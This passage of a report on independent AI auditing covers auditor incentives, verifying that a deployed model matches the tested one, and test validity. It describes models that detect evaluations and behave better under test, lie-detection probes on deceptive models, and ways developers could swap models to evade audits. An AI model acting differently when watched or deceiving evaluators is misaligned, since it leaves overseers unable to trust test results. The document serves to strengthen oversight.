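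Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also remove competition between IVOs. That competition is supposed to drive IVOs to improve their tests, and it is one of the main attractions of Fathom's plan.

The Gujarat evidence supports Scholl's view of licences. The regulator there could strike off dishonest auditors, but false reports were still common because nobody routinely checked the work. His objection to random assignment is less convincing. Gujarat's auditors could not compete for clients in the experiment, but in its second year they could earn more by being accurate. A similar scheme could reward AI evaluators for finding problems that others miss. It would need a trusted way to measure accuracy, and the quantity audited in Gujarat was much easier to measure.

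Stronger legal duties could also lead a developer's staff to give honest evaluators less help. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement.

### Remedies measured against the Gujarat design

Most proposals copy only some of the Gujarat changes.

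| Remedy | Outside party assigns the auditor | Central fund pays a set fee | Someone repeats the measurements | Accuracy affects pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of payments and ties | No | No | No | No |
| Cooling-off periods and rotation | No | No | No | No |
| Pooled fund | Yes, if the fund also selects | Yes | Only if the fund buys repeat tests | No |
| Assignment by a public body | Yes | Only if the body also pays | No | No |
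| Back-checks alone | No | No | Yes | No |
| Overseer like the US accounting board | No | No | Partly, by inspecting finished audits | Indirectly, through fines |

Disclosing what an auditor receives from a developer takes little effort and lets a regulator judge how far to discount the auditor's report. METR's statement that it accepted free API credits from OpenAI is useful for this reason. But in Gujarat, everyone already knew who paid the auditors, and the audits did not improve. The regulator responded by treating them as useless for enforcement.

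**Cooling-off periods and similar bans** address particular conflicts of interest, such as an evaluator's hope of working for the developer. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who directly owns shares in the company, or whose immediate family does. They would also stop IVOs from selling advice to companies they evaluate, which was Andersen's conflict at Enron. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators after a set period. Rotation can limit how close evaluators and developers become, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting.

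**A pooled fund** would take the payment decision away from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay evaluators. Joining would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop paying. Evaluators would also need a track record, which would be an obstacle for newcomers.

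Kalkar and colleagues would instead make payment a legal duty and keep both companies and IVOs out of the fund's management. Part of the money would go to repeat tests that neither the funders nor the first evaluator could veto, and part to grants that could help new evaluators enter the field. The United States already has a similar arrangement for medicines, in which manufacturers help pay for the government's review of their trial results but don't decide whether to approve them. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, shows the risk of voluntary funding. It has an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million but still depends on Meta for further money.

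**Assignment by a public body** would do the most to give evaluators access, if the law also required developers to admit the evaluators the body chose. California's advisers have suggested that the state consider this. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, which is similar to the assignment in Gujarat but without the central fund. Developers would object to admitting strangers, but secure hardware could partly address this by letting evaluators test a model without giving them its weights. Officials might also favour certain evaluators, so drawing at random from a list of qualified evaluators would be safer than letting officials choose.

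Back-checks on AI models would need a second evaluator to test the same version soon after the first, with equal access and no warning to the first evaluator. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. That would make back-checks possible, but the groups would still want invitations from the same developers. If government testing institutes had a legal right to access the model, they would be better placed to do back-checks, much like the engineering colleges in Gujarat.

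**An overseer of auditors** already exists in American accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by a 2002 law after Enron, decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Companies must pay a fee to fund the PCAOB, but this fee does not pay for their audits. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, spoke in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Copying the PCAOB would therefore add checks on AI evaluators but still let developers choose them.

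The most promising approach combines assigning auditors to developers, with guaranteed access, and back-checking the auditors' reports. METR's experience suggests that changing only who pays auditors would leave much of the pressure on them in place.

### What AI audits would have to show

A regulator could repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI evaluators. The regulator would let developers choose the evaluator for some models, assign evaluators at random for others, and have a third party repeat a random share of the tests. Ideally, the same evaluators would work under both arrangements. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could provide enough cases to begin. But most would cover a few large developers, and results from the same developer tend to be similar, so even several years of data might leave a wide margin of error.

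The Gujarat finding would carry over to AI if evaluators chosen by developers reported fewer or milder problems than the back-checkers, and the gap narrowed when evaluators were assigned randomly. A gap of the same size under both arrangements would point to poor tests or too little time. If there were no gap, the critics would have overestimated the harm of letting developers choose.

Anthropic could provide evidence sooner. It pays Accenture, while METR and other non-profits plan to fund parts of the embedded work themselves. If Accenture and METR tested the same model for the same dangers, and each filed its findings before seeing the other's, their results could be compared like those of company-paid and investor-paid rating agencies. Both need Anthropic's permission to be there, so the comparison could not reveal any pressure that affects them both. A government institute with its own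 right of access would therefore be a useful third tester.

A regulator that received each report both before and after the developer's review could also count the findings that were removed or softened. It would still miss anything the evaluator had decided not to write down.

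## Whether the model tested is the model in use

Assigned evaluators and back-checks would make reports more truthful, but a truthful report can still describe a system that nobody uses. Suppose the evaluator in the running example tests the model in June and accurately reports that it won't help with cyberattacks. In July the developer lets the model browse the web and run code. The report is still accurate about June's system, but a regulator who relies on it in July may be badly mistaken about the system in use.

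The weights can differ between test and use because the developer releases a version from a later stage of training or a quantised copy that is cheaper to run. The system prompt, tools, safety filters and computing budget can differ too. Many models do better when they can reason for longer or make several attempts, so a test on a small computing budget can understate what an attacker with a large one would get from the model.

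Some mismatches are deliberate. An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model can do asks for a version without filters or refusal training. The test then measures the model's abilities rather than the product's behaviour, and the regulator has to know which of the two a result describes.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model ranked second. But testers found that Maverick performed quite differently on other platforms, and Meta acknowledged entering an "experimental chat version", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

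In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, Meta's entry gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this model was customised to please human voters. LMArena then tested the standard version that anyone could download, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models' scores were close together.

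Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that the entry's name included the word "Experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid custom versions. But readers were not told that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality on services that had not yet set the model up properly. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

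The 27 private variants mentioned earlier were also Meta's, from the weeks before this release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found no guarantee that a version on the leaderboard matches the one the public can use. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. This would stop developers from hiding bad scores, but readers would still need a way to match a score to a product. LMArena could match them for Maverick because the standard weights were public, but for a closed model it would have had to take the developer's word for which version was answering.

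### What a record of hashes must contain

The evaluator can link the model it tested to the model in use by recording the hash of the tested weights and signing it together with the result. The machines that serve customers then report the hash of the weights they are running.

Matching hashes are necessary but not enough, because the same weights can behave differently on different services. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two small open models. They always took the most likely next word, which should have removed chance, but the outputs never matched exactly. A useful record therefore needs several entries besides the hashes.

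| Entry | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|
| Number format of the weights | A quantised copy may be less capable, and it has a different hash. |
| Serving software and version | Software differences can change the answers. |
| Sampling settings | They control how much chance enters the choice of each word. |
| System prompt | One sentence can tell the model to accept or refuse security work. |
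| Tools and data sources | A model that can run code can try out its own attack. |
| Safety filters and their thresholds | A filter may block a prompt before the model receives it. |
| Computing budget | More reasoning or more attempts can reveal further abilities. |
| Routing rules | The service may send some requests to a cheaper model. |

The developer can keep any of these entries secret by publishing a commitment to it instead of a plain hash. Some entries change constantly. If the system prompt includes today's date, for example, the developer should hash the prompt's template, because otherwise the record will show a new system every day.

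The parties also have to agree on exactly what each hash covers. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a carelessly specified scheme could give two very different models the same hash even if the hash function is sound. The safest rule is to hash the complete model in the final form that the machine runs.

Developers often train a model further after a test, which changes any hash of its weights. The system by Jin and colleagues, described earlier as a check on a model's answers, can also check this training. The developer publishes the hash of the original model and commits to the model's intermediate states as training proceeds, and a client can later spot-check the training as it would the answers. This gives the regulator good evidence that the new model came from the tested one through the declared training, though it doesn't show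 that the two are equally safe.

### How a public log exposes a substitution

A developer that kept this record private could rewrite it without anyone noticing. In a public *append-only log*, the operator can add entries, but nobody can alter or remove an old one without leaving evidence.

The log can use a Merkle tree like the one described earlier, whose final hash is called the *root*. The operator signs and publishes each new root, and anyone can then ask for two kinds of short proof. An *inclusion proof* shows that a given entry is under the root, and takes only about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. A *consistency proof* shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's log, unchanged, with any new entries added at the end. Outside witnesses save and compare the roots so that the operator can't show one log to the regulator and another to customers.

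Suppose the log records that version A passed the cyberattack test in June, and the developer switches to version B in July. The developer has three choices.

1. It can add B to the log, and everyone will see that B has no test result.
2. It can change the June entry so that the result appears to belong to B. The root will then no longer match the witnesses' copies.
3. It can log nothing and serve B under A's name.

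The log alone can't detect the third. But customers' software can request a signed hardware report before sending a prompt, find that the reported hash is missing from the log, and refuse to connect. The same check also protects individuals. Gloria Z notes that a public log of releases makes it harder to serve a doctored version to one targeted user.

### Statistical checks through an API

Few developers offer such hardware reports today. An outsider can still compare a service's answers with those of a known copy of the model. Cai and colleagues treat this as a test of the hypothesis

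P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)

which means that for any prompt x, the service gives each possible answer y with the same probability as the advertised model. One version of the test runs as follows.

1. The tester sends a set of prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, called the *reference model*, with the same settings.

2. It measures how alike any two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.

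3. It computes MMD² = S + R − 2C, where MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. S is the average similarity between two of the service's answers, R the average between two of the reference model's, and C the average between one of each. If S and R are both 12 and C is 9, the result is 6. If both sides run the same model, C should be about 12 as well and the result close to zero.

4. It shuffles all the answers into two random groups and computes the figure again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a figure at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

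The test often misses the changes a provider is most likely to make. Cai and colleagues used 25 prompts and simulated 100 audits for each comparison. For smaller models, the test detected a quantised copy less than 20% of the time. The detection rate was higher for larger models, but when the provider used the quantised copy for only 20% of answers, it fell to about the level of chance.

Other methods failed on the same kind of change. Programs trained on 10,000 answers from each version distinguished quantised models from the originals with only about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, although earlier work had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because it rarely states even its own size correctly and a system prompt can make it claim another identity. The probabilities the model assigns to each word give a stronger signal,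 but the provider decides whether to reveal them. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the 20 most likely words, and Anthropic's returned none.

A dishonest provider might also recognise a test and answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

### Allowing for honest differences

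An honest service can fail these tests too, because providers choose their own sampling settings and system prompts and seldom document them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. A copy of the advertised model scores every answer from the service:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s measures how unlikely each token is under the copy, H is the typical value of s at that point, and σ² is the normal variation in s. A high z means the advertised model would probably not have written the answer.

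The method next adjusts the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, until the scores of the whole batch average about zero. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so this adjustment removes most of their effect. A substitute model leaves a few answers with unusual scores even after the adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit. Mei and colleagues set this limit by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and choosing a value that would cause false alarms at most 5% of the time in each.

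They collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 ordinary, honest services that offered one of two open models. With 200 requests per audit, the method falsely flagged each honest service in at most 6.9% of audits. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The table shows how often the method detected a substitute that answered 10% of the requests meant for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

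| Substitute | Short, 200 requests | Long, 200 requests | Short, 400 requests | Long, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% | 62% | 93% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Sibling model with a different design | 73% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling | 83% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Model from another company (DeepSeek) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

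The second row is the worrying one because, on long answers, the method almost never detected the previous release when it came from the developer's own platform. The detection rate stayed at or below 7% even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. Services that had quantised the model to four bits also passed on short answers. However, a service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. This result is useful to a regulator because the system prompt is part of what the evaluator tested, though someone checking only the weights would call it a false alarm.

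Mei and colleagues built the substitution cases by mixing collected answers, so a provider that tried to evade the test might escape detection more often. In their comparison, the rank-based test and the MMD test both missed every 10% substitution once the tests had to allow for honest differences. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves, so another team should repeat the comparison.

These checks suit a regulator who wants to know whether a cloud company is serving the open model it advertises. They are much less useful for the model in the running example, because the auditor needs its own copy of the model and the developer keeps the weights secret. The evaluator could still save answers from the tested version and later compare them with answers from the public service, since the MMD test needs only answers. That might expose a crude swap, but it would probably miss a safety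 filter that the developer had relaxed only for cyberattack requests, because the answers to ordinary prompts would stay the same.

### What attestation is worth on the developer's own machines

The developer could instead serve its customers from TEEs that report the same code and weights as in the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests this as a way to show that an evaluation used the right model. The loss of speed need not rule this out. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% of total output with 64 simultaneous requests to a small model on one H100, and about 15% with one request at a time.

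But the party with a motive to cheat would own the machines. Gloria Z wrote a paper about this problem during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper shows how much one must assume to trust the hardware's report. MIRI does not necessarily share its conclusions.

The security built into the chips depends on nobody hostile having physical access to the machine. Chip designers mainly wanted to keep out other software. Locked cages and cameras can deter a dishonest data centre employee, but they do little against a company that controls the building and can study its own chips for as long as it likes.

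The report also has to cover everything that affects the software's behaviour, which is hard to achieve. For example, Meta built a service for WhatsApp that summarises messages inside TEEs so that Meta itself can't read them. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the service before launch, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The measurement left out some configuration data loaded into the machine, so an insider could have changed the software's behaviour without changing the hardware's report. The system also relied on the firmware to report its own security updates, and its reports contained nothing to prove that they were recent.

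Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly before launch. It left eight less serious ones open and explained why. Trail of Bits attributes the issues to mistakes in building the system rather than a basic flaw in TEEs, but expects other teams to make similar mistakes. Meta made them despite being a large company with a strong incentive to get this right, so a regulator should hesitate to rely on a newer system that no outsider has reviewed.

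Even a perfect report covers only one protected environment. Gloria Z notes that the operator could start a second one on the same machine, with a different model or no monitoring, and the first one's report would not show it. Customers can protect themselves by setting their software to require a valid report for every connection, because a hidden second model could not produce one. This check doesn't reveal what else the developer is running, which matters more for agreements between governments.

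Finally, the regulator must trust whoever holds the chip manufacturer's keys, which Gloria Z considers the hardest assumption to accept.

### Outside custody, repeated work and fewer trusted parts

Researchers have published many successful attacks on secure processors, including physical attacks. Cryptographic certification has also failed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) showed that a model could earn a certificate for over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on new data of the same kind.

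The certification failure is fairly easy to fix. The developer commits to its model first, and the evaluator then tests it on data independent of the model and its training. Luck and colleagues think secure audits are unlikely if evaluators use public test sets, or reuse a set after the developer has learned much of it. Secret prompts like those in the running example therefore protect the certificate as well as the evaluator's investment, as long as the evaluator keeps writing new ones.

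For the hardware, the most direct remedy is to have an independent company run the data centre or guard a sealed room at the developer's site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready, and warns that current chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. The developer would object that sending its weights to an outside data centre gives thieves another target. A sealed room on its own premises is easier to accept, although the outside guards would have to be there all the time.

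A second remedy is to repeat some of the work elsewhere. The developer commits to each answer as it gives it, and an outsider later picks a random sample and reruns those prompts with the tested weights on a separate secure machine. If another model had answered 1% of requests and each repetition reliably revealed a swap, a sample of 300 would catch at least one about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This works only if the sample comes from a complete log of requests, because a developer that could leave some out would omit the ones it had sent to the other model. Customers' software can help by keeping signed receipts and checking that they appear in the log.

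The third is to have fewer things to trust. For software, Gloria Z recommends the minimal systems and reproducible builds described earlier. Chips are harder to inspect, but several projects now publish designs for security components, and manufacturers have used some of these designs in commercial products. An open design reduces how much reviewers need to trust the manufacturer, but they still need some trust because they can't see how a factory made a particular chip.

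Random repetition is probably the best first step for an ordinary regulator, because it requires less change to the developer's buildings than outside custody and doesn't depend on new chips. A regulator that suspects deliberate fraud by a well-resourced company should also insist on outside custody.

### When a finding should expire

An evaluator can include expiry conditions in its signed result, based on entries in the record. The regulator's software then monitors the log and suspends the result when a relevant entry changes, much as it would handle a revoked credential. The conditions can allow for some changes without cancelling the whole result.

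| Event | What lapses | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the weights or their number format | The whole finding | A new test, which can be shorter if the record shows only minor further training |
| It adds a tool, raises the computing budget or relaxes a filter | Any finding that the system can't or won't do something | A new test of the abilities affected |
| It edits the system prompt or sampling settings | The same findings, provisionally | A rerun of a random sample of the prompts |
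| Someone discloses a flaw in the hardware or its firmware | The claim that the tested model is the one in use | A security update, followed by a new hardware report |
| The test prompts leak | The right to use them on later versions | New prompts |
| A fixed date passes | Any finding of safety | A new test with current methods |

The row on hardware flaws has no grace period. Gloria Z would treat machines running the old firmware as insecure as soon as a flaw becomes known, and WhatsApp's software now rejects machines below a minimum update level. The test result may still be sound, so the evaluator doesn't have to repeat the test.

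The fixed date accounts for changes outside the system. People find better ways to draw dangerous abilities out of a model even when its weights haven't changed, so a finding that "the model could not help with a cyberattack" partly depends on what evaluators knew how to try. Setting the interval requires judgement, but it should be shorter for models that many people can use.

A finding of danger, however, should stand until an evaluator has tested a new version and found the danger gone. If the finding lapsed with every update, a developer could get rid of a bad report by editing one line of the system prompt.

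## Whether AI testing is mature enough to certify

An honest evaluator can test the right version of a model and still mislead the regulator if the test doesn't measure the danger the regulator cares about. Some people who work on AI evaluation think today's tests often don't. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, said people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI, and that accuracy falls as systems become more complex. If they are right, regulators can't rely on a certificate saying that a model won't help with cyberattacks until someone shows that the test behind it measures that risk.

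Others reply that regulators and customers have to make decisions in the meantime. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. On this view, evaluators should report their results now and claim only what their tests support.

The two camps overlap. Mallen also told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Reuel is one of the many co-authors of the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which makes a detailed case for limited conclusions. Most of the disagreement is about how strong the claims in a certificate may be.

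### A competent evaluator with an invalid test

An evaluator is *competent* if it applies a method correctly. A method is *valid* for some purpose if its results support the conclusion people draw from them. Suppose a forensic examiner follows every step of the procedure for comparing a bite mark with a suspect's teeth. The examiner is competent, but the comparison doesn't show that the suspect left the mark if many other people's teeth could have left the same one.

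Kalkar and colleagues take forensic science as a model because it has had to examine validity separately. In a *scientific foundation review*, researchers assess the experimental support for a forensic method, including evidence of what it can do and which conditions affect it. Similarly, the US drug regulator asks for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose, and the nuclear regulator advises engineers to compare computer models of reactor accidents with experiments.

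For the cyberattack test in the running example, the evaluator would need evidence that models with worse results give attackers more help. Accreditation and proficiency tests, described earlier, can show that the evaluator's staff score answers correctly, but not that the test's questions measure how much a model would help an attacker.

Kalkar and colleagues want research institutions to run validation studies of testing methods and publish the materials so that others can repeat the studies. They would not accept a method just because it is widely used or comes from a respected source. Each evaluator would then justify its choice of method, and the body that designates evaluators would check the justification. If nobody has a reliable method for a question, the evaluator would have to disclose that. Otherwise, a regulator could read a certificate that omits a risk as evidence that the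 evaluator tested for it and found no problem.

### What the four AI Assurance Levels mean

The AALs proposed by Brundage and colleagues adapt accounting's distinction between limited and reasonable assurance. Each level combines a length of time, a depth of access and a set of assumptions.

| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
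| AAL-1, limited: usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; the model's reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system gives reliable help with new cyberattacks. |
| AAL-2, moderate: months | Also word probabilities, sample logs, records of computing use and decisions, and staff from across the company | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving it. | The auditor got the same results as the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules. |
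| AAL-3, high: several years | Also the internals of every model, continuous monitoring, and any process or decision it wants to examine | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent. | The company carried out no hidden training run above an agreed size. |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Also tamper-evident records across the hardware, and unannounced inspections by several separately chosen teams | The hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound, and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat. | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it. |

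An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but may miss those that take skill to elicit. An AAL-2 auditor can also catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. An auditor would catch most deliberate concealment only at AAL-3, and an AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive.

An AAL-1 audit also reveals little about the rest of the company. The developer may be using a riskier model internally, or it may protect its public API well but its stored weights badly.

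In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was the peak of current practice and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They expected AAL-2 to become achievable by early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They suggested early 2027 at best for AAL-3 and late 2027 at best for AAL-4, and marked both dates as uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

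They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

Evaluations don't always fit one level. SecureBio had four working days with Astra, less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1. METR read far more internal material at OpenAI than AAL-1 requires, but it had six days, and AAL-2 calls for months. Embedded evaluators could have months. Until evaluators are embedded, a regulator should ask what access the evaluator had and for how long, as well as the level.

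A higher assurance level makes it harder for the developer to deceive the auditor, but it doesn't make a test valid. An AAL-4 audit could show almost beyond doubt that a developer ran a cyberattack test, even if the test is useless. However, several of the sample conclusions in the table don't depend on a valid test of danger. For example, an auditor can confirm from records and interviews that a company followed its release rules. Certificates about a developer's conduct could therefore become reliable well before certificates about a model's safety.

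### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose the evaluator draws 300 prompts at random from the kinds of request that attackers typically make, and the model refuses to help with any of them. The arithmetic is the same as for the 300 repeated answers in the previous section. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and the evaluator finds the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

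(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An evaluator that runs about 300 trials without a failure can report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluator wrote ten attack ideas and reworded each one 30 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of an idea, the evaluator effectively has ten trials. The upper limit is then about 26%.

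Even a valid upper limit of 1% on the failure rate gives little protection against persistent users. If the true rate is 0.5%, the evaluator would see no failures in 300 trials about 22% of the time, but an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attackers also adjust prompts that nearly worked and share the ones that did, rather than choosing prompts at random. A strange string of text that random sampling would almost never produce might defeat the model every time once somebody finds it. The 1% figure is an average over typical requests, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find prompts that defeat the model. An evaluator can learn more about that by giving skilled attackers a fixed amount of time and money and reporting how far they get.

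A model that behaves differently under test is a worse problem. The 300 trials put a limit only on the failure rate during tests. If the model detects the test and behaves better, that rate could be zero while the failure rate in ordinary use is 20%. Running three million trials wouldn't help, because the model could detect those too.

A model can behave differently in tests even if its developer did not intend it to. NPR quotes an open statement by the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. An evaluator with access to logs could compare the model's answers in tests with its answers to similar requests from real users. An evaluator with only an API account can make its prompts look ordinary, but cannot confirm whether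 the model still detected the test.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. Their measurements come from three simulated audits and don't prove a general rule.

In each simulation, a small neural network called a *probe* served as the auditor. The researchers varied the probe's size, its access to the model's internals and the number of queries it could make.

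In the first audit, the probe estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger probe improved the estimates most. Seeing inside the classifiers improved them little, probably because this kind of unfairness is a property of the classifiers' outputs.

In the second audit, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A probe that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's internals improved detection considerably, and extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

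In the third, the probe had to spot lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues scored it by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, the scores were:

| What the probe had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no view of the model's internal layers | 0.90 |
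| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, except in the Mistral model. For this task, a developer could often show an auditor one layer and keep the rest secret without weakening the audit much.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes, which they had trained on models instructed to deceive, on new kinds of lie. In one new setting, a model denied knowing an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often worsened the results on new lies. The probes may have partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, rather than lying in general.

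That drop shows why validity needs its own evidence. An evaluator who certified the lie detector based on the 0.99 would have measured correctly but still misled anyone worried about other lies.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. This is sensible, but their results can't yet show how much of each to require for a cyberattack test. The small classifiers took only five inputs, and the lies came from an existing benchmark. Some charts also show the best of 64 runs, picked by its test score, so an auditor with one attempt would usually do somewhat worse. Repeating the study on a frontier model would require researchers with full access and known right answers. In practice, they would be the developer's own staff or outsiders it trusts a great deal.

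### Audit cards

Readers can judge a limited conclusion only if they know its limits. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for stating them, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. A card has six entries, which the evaluator in the running example might fill in like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Four people, two of them with experience of testing network security |
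| What they evaluated | Whether version A helps with cyberattacks; the finding lapses if the developer adds a tool |
| How they did it | 300 secret prompts, with two people scoring each answer |
| Access and resources | API with safety filters on, no internals, three weeks |
| Integrity | The developer chose the institute, and a grant paid for the work. |
| Review | An outside statistician checked the analysis, and the developer asked for two cuts. |

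The evaluator also justifies its choices and states its assumptions and limitations throughout the card. Here it should say that it assumed its prompts resemble real attackers' requests and that nobody searched systematically for a prompt that would work.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points per item based on how fully it reported that item, not on the quality of the work. A report with no outside review could therefore still get full marks for that item if it admitted this and explained why.

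The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations, at 1.30, and on what they had evaluated, at 1.25. They scored lowest on the entries a stranger most needs. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and 13 of the 20 reports gave no information on it. Integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid, averaged 0.15, and 17 reports gave no information. Scores also varied within companies, with four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

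Reporting may have improved since the last of these reports, because AEF-1 came out after it. A card makes an exaggerated conclusion easier to spot, since the reader can compare the claim with the access the evaluator had, but it can't make a poor test valid.

### A survey on credible verification

Virginia's study of IVOs included a survey of what makes verification credible. The General Assembly gave its technology commission until 1 November 2026 to report on the subject. At Virginia State University's Center for Responsible AI, Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones wrote a study for the commission.

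According to Kalkar and colleagues, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. They saw IVOs as useful mainly where existing oversight falls short or for high-risk uses of AI, where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse". They rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

These findings deserve caution. Kalkar and colleagues don't say how many people responded or how the centre chose them. They also aren't independent of the centre, because one of them, Gabriella Waters, directs it, according to Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)* page. The survey also measured opinions. If its respondents are typical, people may readily trust a certificate from a skilled evaluator even if nobody has shown that the evaluator's test works.

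### Results that would justify stronger certificates

Evaluators can already certify that a model showed a dangerous ability, that a developer ran the tests it said it ran, or that a given testing effort found no failure. Stronger claims would need more evidence.

| Claim | Result that would justify it |
|---|---|
| The test measures real help with cyberattacks. | In controlled trials, people using models that did badly on the test break into practice systems more often than people using models that did well. |
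| The test finds hidden dangers. | Evaluators who don't know which models have planted dangers find nearly all of them and raise few false alarms. |
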